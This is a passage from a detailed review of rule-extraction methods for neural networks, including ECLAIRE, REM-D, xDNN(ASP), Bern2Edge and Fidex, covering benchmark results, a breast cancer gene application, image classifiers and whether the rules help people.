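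| MAGIC (gamma rays or background) | 19,020 | 10 | 64-32-16 | 86.3% |
| MiniBooNE (electron neutrinos or background) | 130,065 | 50 | 128-64-32-16-8 | 97.9% |
| Letters, all 26 | 20,000 | 16 | 128-64 | 95.0% |

The 91.4% accuracy that the paper reports for ECLAIRE's rules on MiniBooNE can't be right. The rules agree with the network on 94.6% of the examples, so their accuracy can be at most 5.4 percentage points below the network's, which puts it at 92.5% or higher. The reported figure and its margin of error are identical to those for hormone-receptor type, so this may be a copying mistake.

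The DeepRED in this comparison is a variant with C5.0, because no up-to-date implementation of the original was available. The baseline is C5.0 trained on the inputs and the network's answers, much like the baseline in the 2016 experiments. The fidelity of the rules was as follows:

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 53% |
| Hormone-receptor type | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.7% | 93% |
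| Tissue type | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| MAGIC | 81.0% | 81.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| MiniBooNE | 86.4% | 87.3% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Letters | 4.1% | 4.0% | 55.7% | 60.3% |

The average number of rules and the running time in seconds, on a 2016 laptop, were:

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 9,150 (391 s) | 3,337 (116 s) | 87 (4 s) | 1 (0.2 s) |
| Hormone-receptor type | 4,141 (329 s) | 1,573 (155 s) | 48 (61 s) | 22 (21 s) |
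| Tissue type | 599 (523 s) | 71 (129 s) | 30 (54 s) | 13 (17 s) |
| MAGIC | 5,143 (708 s) | 3,617 (356 s) | 396 (58 s) | 58 (3 s) |
| MiniBooNE | 263 (3,983 s) | 1,183 (2,981 s) | 1,485 (2,931 s) | 151 (87 s) |
| Letters | 16,203 (2,849 s) | 13,144 (1,577 s) | 1,219 (473 s) | 468 (5 s) |

REM-D took between a quarter and three quarters of DeepRED's time, with almost the same fidelity. Both used C5.0 in this comparison, so the saving must come mainly from early merging.

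ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than DeepRED and REM-D on five tasks and tied with REM-D on tissue type. It also produced far fewer rules on every task except MiniBooNE, where the other two methods have short rule sets only because their trees had to stay very small for the runs to finish within six hours. DeepRED could split a node there only if it held about 3% of the training examples, compared with 0.08% for ECLAIRE. Part of ECLAIRE's speed comes from processing several layers at once, on up to six threads. The other two methods can't do this because they work through the layers in order.

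The number of rules varied widely between runs for the methods that merge term by term. Over five runs on different parts of the XOR data, DeepRED averaged 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of 16,010, while ECLAIRE averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Shams and colleagues had earlier suspected that some trained networks are easier to interpret than others. The 2021 paper instead attributes the variation to decision trees, which change noticeably when the training data change a little, and to substitution, which multiplies these differences. This fits the calculation above, in which one extra alternative per term made the result 315 times as large.

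### How much the hidden layers help

The comparison with the baseline is more revealing, because the baseline ignores the hidden layers. Apart from XOR, ECLAIRE's largest lead over the baseline is 2 percentage points, on MAGIC. It leads by 1.7 points on hormone-receptor type, 0.5 on MiniBooNE and 0.1 on tissue type, and trails by 4.6 on the letters. It also produced 2 to 10 times as many rules as the baseline and took 3 to 100 times as long. The minimum node size for each method was chosen by its results on the test data, which makes all the figures somewhat too favorable.

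For tissue type, fidelity isn't very informative, because 91.3% of the tumors are the same type. The paper therefore also reports AUC, the probability that a model scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. ECLAIRE reached 77.4% and the baseline 72.5%, so the hidden layers may help more with the rarer type than you would expect from the fidelity.

The letters show a weakness that ECLAIRE shares with DeepRED. With 26 classes, few examples meet the conditions of any one hidden-layer rule, and C5.0 has trouble learning to predict something that is almost always false. CART, another tree learner, did much better on this task. With CART, ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 85.3% with 3,706 rules, but the baseline's rose to 85.2% with only 1,094. Adding the inputs as one more layer in step 2 raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 88.8%, with 4,800 rules. DeepRED and REM-D stayed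 at about 10%.

On XOR, looking inside the network seems to help a great deal. The class depends on whether exactly one of the first two inputs is above 0.5, and the other eight inputs are noise. ECLAIRE's rules rarely use the noise inputs, while many of DeepRED's and REM-D's do. But ECLAIRE still produced 87 rules, though two would be enough to describe this function.

The baseline may also have failed on XOR more because of C5.0 than because it ignored the hidden layers. C5.0 was always run with winnowing, which discards seemingly irrelevant inputs before growing the tree, and in XOR each relevant input looks irrelevant by itself. *xDNN(ASP)* reports that an ordinary decision tree from Weka was right on 84.4% of the examples in the same task. ECLAIRE's rules were right on 91.8%, so their lead shrinks from 39 percentage points over C5.0 to about 7 over the Weka tree. This comparison is only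 rough because the Weka tree learned from the true classes, not the network's answers.

On MiniBooNE, running ECLAIRE with half of the training data roughly halved the running time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by less than 0.5 points. Using only every third hidden layer had a similar effect, which suggests that the layers contain largely the same information.

### Not merging at all

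In the opening example, the rules for two hidden layers grow from 157 before merging to as many as 3.5 billion afterwards, so an obvious remedy is to leave them unmerged. xDNN(ASP), a system from New Mexico State University described in January 2026, does this. It stores each layer's rules as a program in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. When someone enters an example, a general-purpose solver works out which conditions on the first hidden layer follow from the inputs, then which conditions on the next layer follow from those, and so on up to the class.

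The authors illustrate this with a small network that they trained on two-input XOR, with four neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The program has six rules (neurons count from 0, and the thresholds are rounded):

- IF h(2,0) ≤ −0.37 THEN class 0
- IF NOT (h(2,0) ≤ −0.37) THEN class 1
- IF h(1,1) ≤ 0.22 THEN h(2,0) ≤ −0.37
- IF h(1,1) > 0.75 THEN h(2,0) ≤ −0.37
- IF neither input is on THEN h(1,1) ≤ 0.22
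- IF both inputs are on THEN h(1,1) > 0.75

Only two of the six hidden neurons appear. The NOT in the second rule is true when the solver can't derive the condition from the other rules. The program therefore doesn't need separate rules for h(2,0) > −0.37, but if the rules for h(2,0) ≤ −0.37 miss some cases, the program assigns those cases to class 1.

According to *xDNN(ASP)*, the program grows in proportion to the network. That should hold as long as the trees don't split the same neuron at more and more thresholds. The paper doesn't give the number of rules for its test networks, though it says the whole program could be difficult to read.

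The main test of xDNN(ASP) used the ten-input XOR task from the ECLAIRE benchmark, but with only one hidden layer of 32 to 128 neurons. The networks were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate, and the extracted programs 92.6% to 94%. The paper compares the programs' accuracy with ECLAIRE's 91.8%, but that figure comes from a different network with three hidden layers. When ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED were run on the same networks as xDNN(ASP), xDNN(ASP) was the most accurate for all five designs. In one design, ECLAIRE's accuracy varied from about 65% to 99.5% across parts of the data.

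This second comparison does use the same networks, but they don't suit ECLAIRE, which is supposed to benefit from pooling the rules of several layers. They also can't be used to test whether errors build up from layer to layer in xDNN(ASP). What the paper calls fidelity compares only the accuracies of the network and the rules, not their individual answers.

On a harder version of the task, parity of three inputs among ten, the networks were still right in 90.3% to 92.3% of cases, but the programs in only 80.7% to 83.4%. The gap between them grew from at most 2.5 percentage points to between 8 and 10.

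Keeping the layers separate preserves information that merging destroys. For example, each hidden neuron can be scored by multiplying how often it occurs in the THEN parts of the rules by how often it occurs in the IF parts. In a network with 128 hidden neurons, only a few had high scores. A second network, trained with just ten hidden neurons, did about as well. This is consistent with the scores, though a smaller network can be tried without extracting rules.

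### Conditions on weighted sums

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) avoids substitution in another way, because every condition in its rules already refers to the network's inputs. The method is designed to run classifiers on small, low-power chips, and it needs a special kind of network. It usually trains a compact network to imitate a larger one. The compact network's activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves whose shape depends on a few adjustable numbers, so training can give each neuron its own curve.

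The method divides each neuron's curve into sections. The boundaries are the points where the curve turns from rising to falling or the reverse, the points where its curvature changes direction, and some evenly spaced points in between. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, a section of the curve corresponds to a range for the weighted sum of the inputs. A condition might look like this (the numbers are invented):

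0.2 ≤ 1.3x₂ − 0.8x₅ + 0.4x₇ ≤ 0.9

Gamal El-Din and colleagues then build rules from these conditions:

1. Test every single condition as a rule. Its class is the network's most common answer among the training examples that meet the condition.
2. Keep the rule if it covers enough examples and a large enough share of them (85% in the experiments) have that class. Otherwise add a condition on another neuron, up to a total of two or three.
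3. Choose a small set from these candidates, always adding the rule that covers the most new examples, with penalties for overlap.
4. Set all but the largest weights in each condition to zero, and train a small decision tree for the examples that no rule covers.

Since a condition can compare inputs with each other, the rules no longer need a staircase of single-input thresholds to approximate a slanted boundary such as Zilke's x₁ ≥ x₂. But the conditions come only from the first hidden layer. The deeper layers affect the rules only through the network's outputs, so the rules don't describe what happens inside those layers.

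On MAGIC, the results look much better than ECLAIRE's:

| | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.8 | 84.6% | 87.4% |
| Bern2Edge, broader coverage | 44 | 1.9 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, fewer rules | 24 | 1.9 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

The two sets of rules come from different networks. Gamal El-Din and colleagues copied ECLAIRE's results from the 2021 paper, which used a network with ordinary ReLU neurons. Their own rules come from a Bernstein network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and their fidelity score measures agreement with that network. Part of the difference may be because one network is easier to imitate than the other.

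They also give ECLAIRE's fidelity on MAGIC as 89.4%, but the 2021 paper reports 87.4%. The fidelities they list for DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE are the ones for breast-cancer tissue type, apparently copied from the wrong rows. The mistake makes the older methods look better than they were.

The rule counts aren't directly comparable either. On MAGIC, each condition in Bern2Edge's 44 rules has up to three weights and two limits, so the rules contain roughly 400 numbers, not counting the small decision tree. ECLAIRE's 396 rules have about 1,500 terms with one number each. By this count, ECLAIRE's rule set is less than four times as large as Bern2Edge's, although it has nine times as many rules. A weighted sum of three measurements is also harder to interpret than a threshold on one.

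On census income data, the method produced 29 to 85 rules for five networks of up to 128 hidden neurons, and the rules covered 78% to 96% of the test examples. The rules and the small decision tree together were 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the network. Rule sets that covered more examples were less accurate on the examples they covered.

### The largest network so far

The largest network from which any of these methods has extracted rules is the one for breast-cancer tissue type. It has about 130,000 weights, 98% of them between the 1,004 inputs and the first hidden layer. ECLAIRE extracted rules from it in less than a minute, REM-D in about two minutes and the DeepRED variant in about nine, so even the methods with exponential worst-case growth finished. The deepest ordinarily trained network, for MiniBooNE, has five hidden layers and about 17,000 weights.

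The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to extract rules from it. DeepRED's 2016 version failed in most of its runs on the artif-I network, which has 110 weights, while its successor handled a network more than a thousand times as large. The difficulty depends on how many alternatives each tree yields and how many terms those alternatives contain. The tissue-type task had fewer than 1,700 examples, nearly all of one class, which tends to keep trees small.

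Gamal El-Din and colleagues did start from larger networks. Their original census network has about 570,000 weights, but the rules describe the much smaller networks that imitate it. They also put Bernstein polynomials into TinyBERT, a small language model, but didn't extract rules from it. The layers they replaced take the model's internal activations as input, and they expected rules about these to mean little to a reader.

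## What have extracted rules been used for, and on which networks?

The most detailed application of a DeepRED-style method is in breast cancer research. *REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) applied REM-D, the variant that merges rules early, to two networks that classify tumors by the activity of about 1,000 genes. Shams and colleagues hoped doctors would check the extracted rules, adjust them and combine them with rules from other sources.

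The data came from METABRIC, a public data set on 1,980 breast cancer patients. The first network predicts whether a tumor's tissue type is ductal or lobular. Pathologists normally see this under the microscope, and researchers know little about how it relates to the genes. The second predicts whether the tumor is ER-positive or ER-negative, which helps to determine whether hormone therapy can work. Both tasks and network layouts reappeared in the ECLAIRE benchmark. The results come from five splits of the data (medians for the number of rules and the terms per rule, averages for the rest), and the last row follows from the number of patients of each type:

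| | Tissue type | Hormone-receptor type |
|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 88.2% | 95.7% |
| Rule accuracy | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Fidelity | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| Number of rules | 137 | 103 |
| Terms per rule | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the more common type | 91.3% | 76.1% |

Calling every tumor ductal would be more accurate than using the tissue-type network or its rules. The network may still be useful, because Shams and colleagues accounted for the unequal class sizes in training and chose the network by AUC, which doesn't reward always guessing the larger class. But these figures don't show how well the rules recognise the 147 lobular tumors.

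The figures show how often the rules repeat the network's mistakes. With two classes, exactly one of the two is right whenever the rules and the network disagree. For tissue type, they disagree on 11.6% of tumors, and the rules are right on slightly more than half of those. The network is wrong on 11.8% of all tumors, so the rules must repeat only about half of its mistakes. For hormone-receptor type, they repeat 56%. Lal and Mithal's trees had a similar weakness.

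### Comparing the rules with known biology

Two of the published rules for tissue type are as follows, with gene activity scaled to between 0 and 1 and the terms of the second rule in a different order:

- IF CDH1 > 0.4 AND OTUD6B > 0.35 THEN ductal
- IF CDH1 ≤ 0.33 AND MTUS1 > 0.5 AND AURKA ≤ 0.12 AND RECQL4 ≤ 0.13 AND ABAT ≤ 0.24 THEN lobular

CDH1 appears in the rules more often than any other gene. Every ductal rule that uses it requires its activity to be above a threshold, while nearly 80% of the lobular rules that use it require its activity to be below one. This agrees with earlier research that found CDH1 less active in lobular tumors. A list of important genes wouldn't have allowed this comparison, because it wouldn't show whether high or low activity of a gene indicated each tumor type.

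This agreement isn't a discovery, though, because Shams and colleagues deliberately added CDH1 and three other genes to a starting set of 1,000 linked to breast cancer, after earlier studies had found that these four differ between the two tissue types. The network didn't have to use CDH1, so its prominence is weak evidence that the network learned something real. For three other genes that appear often in the rules (AURKA, FOXM1 and HYOU1), high activity points to ductal tumors and low activity to lobular ones in at least 95% of the rules that use them. Shams and colleagues present this as a possible biological difference, which other data would have to confirm.

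They also entered the 50 most frequent genes from the ductal rules into g:Profiler, a tool that checks whether a list contains more genes from a known biological process than expected by chance. The two main groups of processes concerned the cell cycle and the maintenance of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. However, nearly all the candidate genes came from breast cancer research, so even 50 candidates picked at random might include more genes from some processes than 50 picked from the whole genome. A stricter test would compare the 50 most frequent genes with the other 954 candidates.

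In January 2021, the abstract by Shams and colleagues called the rule sets "biologically relevant". The April version of the abstract no longer does.

### Adjusting the rules and adding others

REM ranks rules higher if they are accurate, short and widely applicable. An expert can also name favorite genes, and REM then ranks rules with those genes higher. To demonstrate this, Shams and colleagues picked four genes at random and treated them as an expert's choice. Three of the four then appeared more often in the top 70% of the rules. This result was almost guaranteed, since the method adds points to any rule that contains a favorite gene. The experiment doesn't show that real expert knowledge would improve the predictions.

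Shams and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict hormone-receptor type from 13 clinical variables, such as age and tumor size. The tree was 81% accurate and yielded 29 rules. They added these to the rules from the gene network and predicted the class with the most applicable rules for each patient. The combined set was slightly more accurate than the network's rules alone, so rules from a neural network and a decision tree can work together in one model even though they use different kinds of data.

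However, the 13 clinical variables include the patient's chemotherapy and hormone therapy. Doctors use the hormone-receptor type to choose the treatment, so the tree's predictions of that type may partly rely on treatment decisions made after it was known. The published tree first tests a variable called CT, apparently the code for chemotherapy. Such rules would be of little use for a new patient who hasn't been treated.

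Other uses remained proposals. Shams and colleagues sketch a hypothetical scenario in which the predicted hormone-receptor type feeds into rules from a cancer staging manual. They also suggest that a doctor could lower a patient's body mass index in the model to see whether the predicted treatment outcome improves. However, neither network predicts treatment outcomes or takes body mass index as an input. Even with suitable data, a change in the prediction wouldn't prove that losing weight helps.

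They also invented the patient whose prediction they explain, giving each gene a random activity between 0 and 1. They listed four rules for the ductal class that applied to this patient. All four require CDH1 to be above a threshold, so the explanation is easy to follow. But genes influence each other, so a random combination of activities may not resemble any actual tumor.

Shams and colleagues report no test in which clinicians used the rules, although one of them works in oncology. Some captions in *REM* describe the favorite genes as chosen by clinicians, but the text makes clear that they were chosen at random. *Interpretable Data Analysis for Bench-to-Bedside Research*, a presentation of REM at NeurIPS 2021, says in its abstract that the system "enables the clinicians to validate and calibrate" rules, but it mentions no trial either.

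### Why single pixels make poor conditions

A gene has the same meaning in every patient, but a pixel's meaning can change from one image to another. When a zero is centered, the middle pixel of the image lies in its hole. If the zero moves a few pixels to the left, that pixel may be part of the stroke, and a rule that requires it to be blank no longer applies. DeepRED could separate most zeros from other digits with one pixel only because the MNIST digits are centered and similar in size. In ordinary photographs, a truck can appear anywhere, at any size and angle.

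Convolutional networks handle this with filters, which are sets of shared weights that respond to a pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. Rules could refer to these responses instead of pixels, but a reader would then need to know what each filter detects.

Heat maps, the usual alternative to rules, highlight the parts of an image that affected the network's answer. Bologna, Boutay and colleagues point out in *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) that a heat map may highlight a mole whether the network classifies it as malignant or benign, without showing what makes the difference. A rule has to state conditions that lead to one class and not the other, and anyone can check these conditions on new images.

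### Splitting the network in two

Bologna and Fossati (2020), in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, divide a convolutional network into its filters and the dense layers on top of them. They extract rules in four steps:

1. Round every filter response to one of 50 or 100 levels before it enters the dense layers, so that the possible thresholds are known, as in a DIMLP.
2. Extract rules that predict the class from the filter responses.
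3. For each of these rules, ask of every training image whether it satisfies the whole IF part.
4. Extract a second set of rules that answers this yes/no question from the pixels, using the convolutional layers and similarly rounded pixel values.

ECLAIRE later also described whole IF parts at once.

For MNIST, the first set had 1,570 rules with an average of 11.6 terms. They matched the network on 98.3% of the test images and were 97.8% accurate. C4.5 trained directly on the pixels produced 392 rules, which were 88.4% accurate. However, the comparison favors the network's rules. Some images satisfy rules for several classes, a conflict that can't be resolved from the rules alone. Bologna and Fossati count the answer as correct whenever one of those classes matches the network's.

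The 98.3% also applies only to rules about filter responses, which are hard to interpret. Bologna and Fossati report no fidelity for the many pixel rules derived from them. The filter-response rule with the widest coverage, 2,479 training images, turned into 157 pixel rules. A rule for the digit 8, ranked 168th with 496 images, turned into 218. The lowest count among their four examples is 124. If each of the top 168 rules turned into that many, there would be more than 20,000 pixel rules from those alone.

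To make the pixel rules easier to understand, Bologna and Fossati average the images that a rule covers, then mark on the averaged image the pixels that its conditions use. For the digit 8, many of the marked pixels lie in the lower hole and must be dark. For the digit 1, most lie just outside the edges of the stroke. This image shows readers which shapes the rule covers, though the rule itself refers only to individual pixels.

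### A rule that exposed a suspicious corner

Bologna and Fossati also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, using 2,637 for training and 660 for testing. They reduced each photograph from 224 by 224 pixels in color to 28 by 28 in gray to save computing time. The networks were about 82% accurate. The method's first step extracted 222 rules from one of them, with 94.5% fidelity and 80.3% accuracy, whereas C4.5 trained on the pixels reached at most 72.1% accuracy.

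One of the pixel rules for benign lesions requires pixels in the top left corner, where there is usually no lesion, to be darker than certain thresholds. Bologna and Fossati checked the training data and found that dark corners were more common in benign images, possibly because of how the photographs were taken. A network that relied on this could fail on pictures from another clinic.

This is the clearest example among these studies of researchers finding a possible flaw through an extracted rule. The rule doesn't prove that the network uses the corner, just as ProPublica's model didn't prove that COMPAS uses race. Brightening the corner and running the network again would show whether the network uses it for a given image, but Bologna and Fossati don't report such a test.

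For the malignant lesions, they noticed that many conditions fall on dark parts of the lesion and suggest that these might mark local irregularities. They leave open whether physicians would consider the conditions medically relevant. The pixel rules they show cover only three to six training images each, so some may describe little more than chance similarities between those images.

### One rule for every training image

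Fidex, an algorithm by Bologna and colleagues, builds a rule for a single image. It works on networks with a staircase layer after the input, as in a DIMLP. Suppose the network classifies an image as a 7. Fidex starts with an empty rule, which covers every training image. The network classifies about one in ten of those as a 7, so the rule's fidelity is about 10%. Fidex then adds the condition that raises the fidelity most, and repeats this until the network classifies every covered training image as a 7 or the rule reaches a maximum length.

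FidexGlo runs this procedure for every training image, then selects rules in order of how many images they cover until at least one rule covers each training image. Its running time grows with the square of the number of training images. One extraction took about 13 hours on 128 processors, so ten times as many images would take nearly two months. The earlier DIMLP algorithm was more sensitive to image size, since its running time grew with the fourth power of the number of inputs.

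An image of 64 by 64 pixels with 255 thresholds per pixel gives more than a million conditions, so FidexGlo ignores a random selection of pixels and thresholds at each step. In the test with the largest images, it ignored 95% of the pixels and 95% of the thresholds, which left about 2,600 conditions to try.

On four small tables of data, FidexGlo needed between 2 and 31 rules on average to describe ensembles and support vector machines, another type of classifier. An average of 2.4 rules with one condition each predicted divorce from 54 attributes with 97.7% accuracy. That result may be due more to the data than to the method, because one or two attributes must be almost enough to predict divorce.

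Images required far more rules. The image tasks included recognising happy faces and finding cracks in photographs of buildings. The networks for these two tasks were adapted from VGG, a 16-layer convolutional network already trained on ordinary photographs. They are much deeper than any network that DeepRED has handled, but FidexGlo uses only their outputs and the thresholds at the input, so its rules don't describe the layers in between.

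One rule for cracks covers 4,549 training images, more than a quarter of those with cracks. The average of these images has a dark spot near the middle and is bright elsewhere, which matches the rule's conditions. Bologna and colleagues conclude that the network responds to a dark area in the center. If so, it might misclassify a dark stain as a crack. Someone could test this with a few photographs of stains.

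### Patches instead of pixels

In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (December 2025), Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues apply this rule-extraction algorithm to larger units. They cut every image into overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels (8 by 8 for faces) and train a first network to predict the class of the whole image from a single patch and its position. A digit image has 484 patches, each with a probability for ten classes, which gives 4,840 probabilities. A second network classifies the image from these probabilities and the original pixels. The rules describe the second network and can use both the probabilities and the pixels.

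One rule for the digit 0 requires three patches to look enough like parts of a zero and one pixel to be nearly black. It covers 3,362 training images, more than half of the zeros, and matches the network on every training and test image it covers. A rule for the digit 9 requires patches around the loop to look like parts of a 9. An 8 could also meet those conditions, so the rule also requires that a patch near the bottom not look like part of an 8. Such a rule is much closer to how a person might explain the difference between an 8 and a 9 than a list of gray values is.

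Boutay and colleagues tested the method on the digits, the happy faces and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The results can be set beside those of FidexGlo:

| Images | Conditions on | Rules | Terms per rule | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | pixels | 1,104 | 14.2 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
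| Digits | pixels | 6,064 | 5.6 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Digits | patches and pixels | 1,825 | 3.2 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Happy faces | pixels | 6,765 | 4.4 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 93.1% |
| Happy faces | patches and pixels | 7,277 | 3.8 | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | patches and pixels | 22,233 | 4.0 | 92.7% | 72.8% | 76.6% |

Using patches instead of pixels reduced the number of rules for digits by about 70% and raised fidelity, but it didn't help with faces. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, and each patch result comes from a single run, while the pixel results are averages of ten runs.

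The first network may be one reason for the poor result on faces. Its accuracy on the test patches was 75.29%, exactly the share of test images that aren't happy, and Boutay and colleagues say that it almost always predicts "non-happy". (They put the share of happy faces at 33.4%, but by the counts in *Fidex and FidexGlo* it is about 25%.) Its probabilities can still vary from patch to patch, so they aren't necessarily useless, but they seem to carry little information.

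### How the rules break down on harder images

For CIFAR-10, the rule set has almost one rule for every two training images. As with the earlier DIMLP rules, the fidelity figures count images without a rule as agreement. Removing those images from the calculation gives a better idea of what the rules can do:

| | Digits | Happy faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images for each rule in the set | 33 | 4 | 2 |
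| Average number of training images a rule covers | 473 | 23 | 6 |
| Test images without a rule | 2.1% | 16.0% | 24.4% |
| Reported fidelity | 99.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Fidelity where at least one rule applies | 99.0% | 89.9% | 69.0% |

The rules for CIFAR-10 match the network's answer on only about 52% of all test images. They contradicted the network on about a third of the images where they applied. All of these rules matched the network perfectly on the training images, so many of them must describe coincidences in a few images. Boutay and colleagues attribute the large number of rules to the variety of positions, sizes and angles in the photographs. Patches don't solve this problem, because every condition still refers to a fixed place in the image.

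Some conditions are also hard to interpret. One rule for trucks requires one patch to look like part of a frog and another to look like part of a ship. Boutay and colleagues suggest that the truck's colors resemble those in frog pictures, and that the line between the truck and its wheels resembles the line between a ship and the water. The rule covers seven training images and one test image. It correctly classifies the test image as a truck, which the network fails to do.

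Some rules include conditions such as whether an image patch looks like part of a frog. The reader has to trust a separate neural network to judge this, and that network picks the right class for 33% of CIFAR-10 patches. The rules don't show how it decides, so the conditions themselves still need explaining. With smaller patches, this network was less useful, and the rules used only pixels.

Boutay and colleagues describe two other methods that label filters with concepts. ERIC (2020) treats each filter as on or off and relies on people to choose its concept. NeSyFOLD (2024) allows several concepts per filter and assigns them automatically, but someone must first mark the objects in the images, such as the beds in pictures of bedrooms, and most data sets lack these labels. Unlike a rule about fixed patches, a rule about beds can apply wherever the bed is in the image.

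If no rule in the set applies to an image, or the applicable rules disagree, Fidex can build a new one for that image. Building rules for single images may be the more practical use of the method, since a user who wants to understand one decision needs only a rule of three or four terms, not the full set of 22,233 rules. The new rule is guaranteed to cover the image, but it can be just as coincidental as the others.

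### Rules for language models

None of these papers extracts rules from a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Gamal El-Din and colleagues didn't extract any from their modified TinyBERT either. Bologna had earlier extracted rules from a sentiment classifier for texts, but it was a convolutional network with one convolutional layer.

Choosing conditions would be as difficult for text as for images. Like a condition on a fixed pixel, "the fifth word is *not*" is a poor condition, because inserting one word at the beginning shifts all the others. Rules would need to refer to something that keeps its meaning in different positions, such as a feature the model has learned. Shams and colleagues similarly propose running REM-D for images on concepts that people recognise instead of pixels. For recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, they suggest extracting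 rules at every step and then merging the results, but they tested neither idea.

### Do the rules help people?

These papers mostly justify using rules by assuming that people understand them. Shams and colleagues cite user studies in which feature importance, a score for how much each input influenced a prediction, didn't necessarily help people understand a model. They take this as a reason to use rules instead, but the finding doesn't show that 137 rules about genes would help people more.

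Comparisons between rule-extraction methods often don't involve human readers. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* compares the rules that five methods extracted from neural networks on 15 data sets, using eight numerical measures of explainability. Such measures make comparisons easy, but like Zilke's term count, they don't test the rules on people.

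The two 2025 image papers come from a European project on predicting the side effects of radiotherapy, which aims to use explanations in conversations with patients. But their experiments use public benchmark data, and the researchers themselves interpreted the rules they give as meaningful examples. In the skin-lesion study, too, Bologna and Fossati had to guess what the marked pixels might mean.

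A direct test would show one group of doctors only the network's predictions and another group the predictions with the rules, and compare how many of the network's errors each group catches. The results from REM suggest that the rules could help by showing doctors which tumors to check again. If doctors took a second look at every tumor on which the rules and the tissue-type network disagree, they would review 11.6% of the tumors and find about half of the network's errors. But any reasonably accurate second model could provide such a warning, so the test would also need a third group that sees a second model's answers without the rules.
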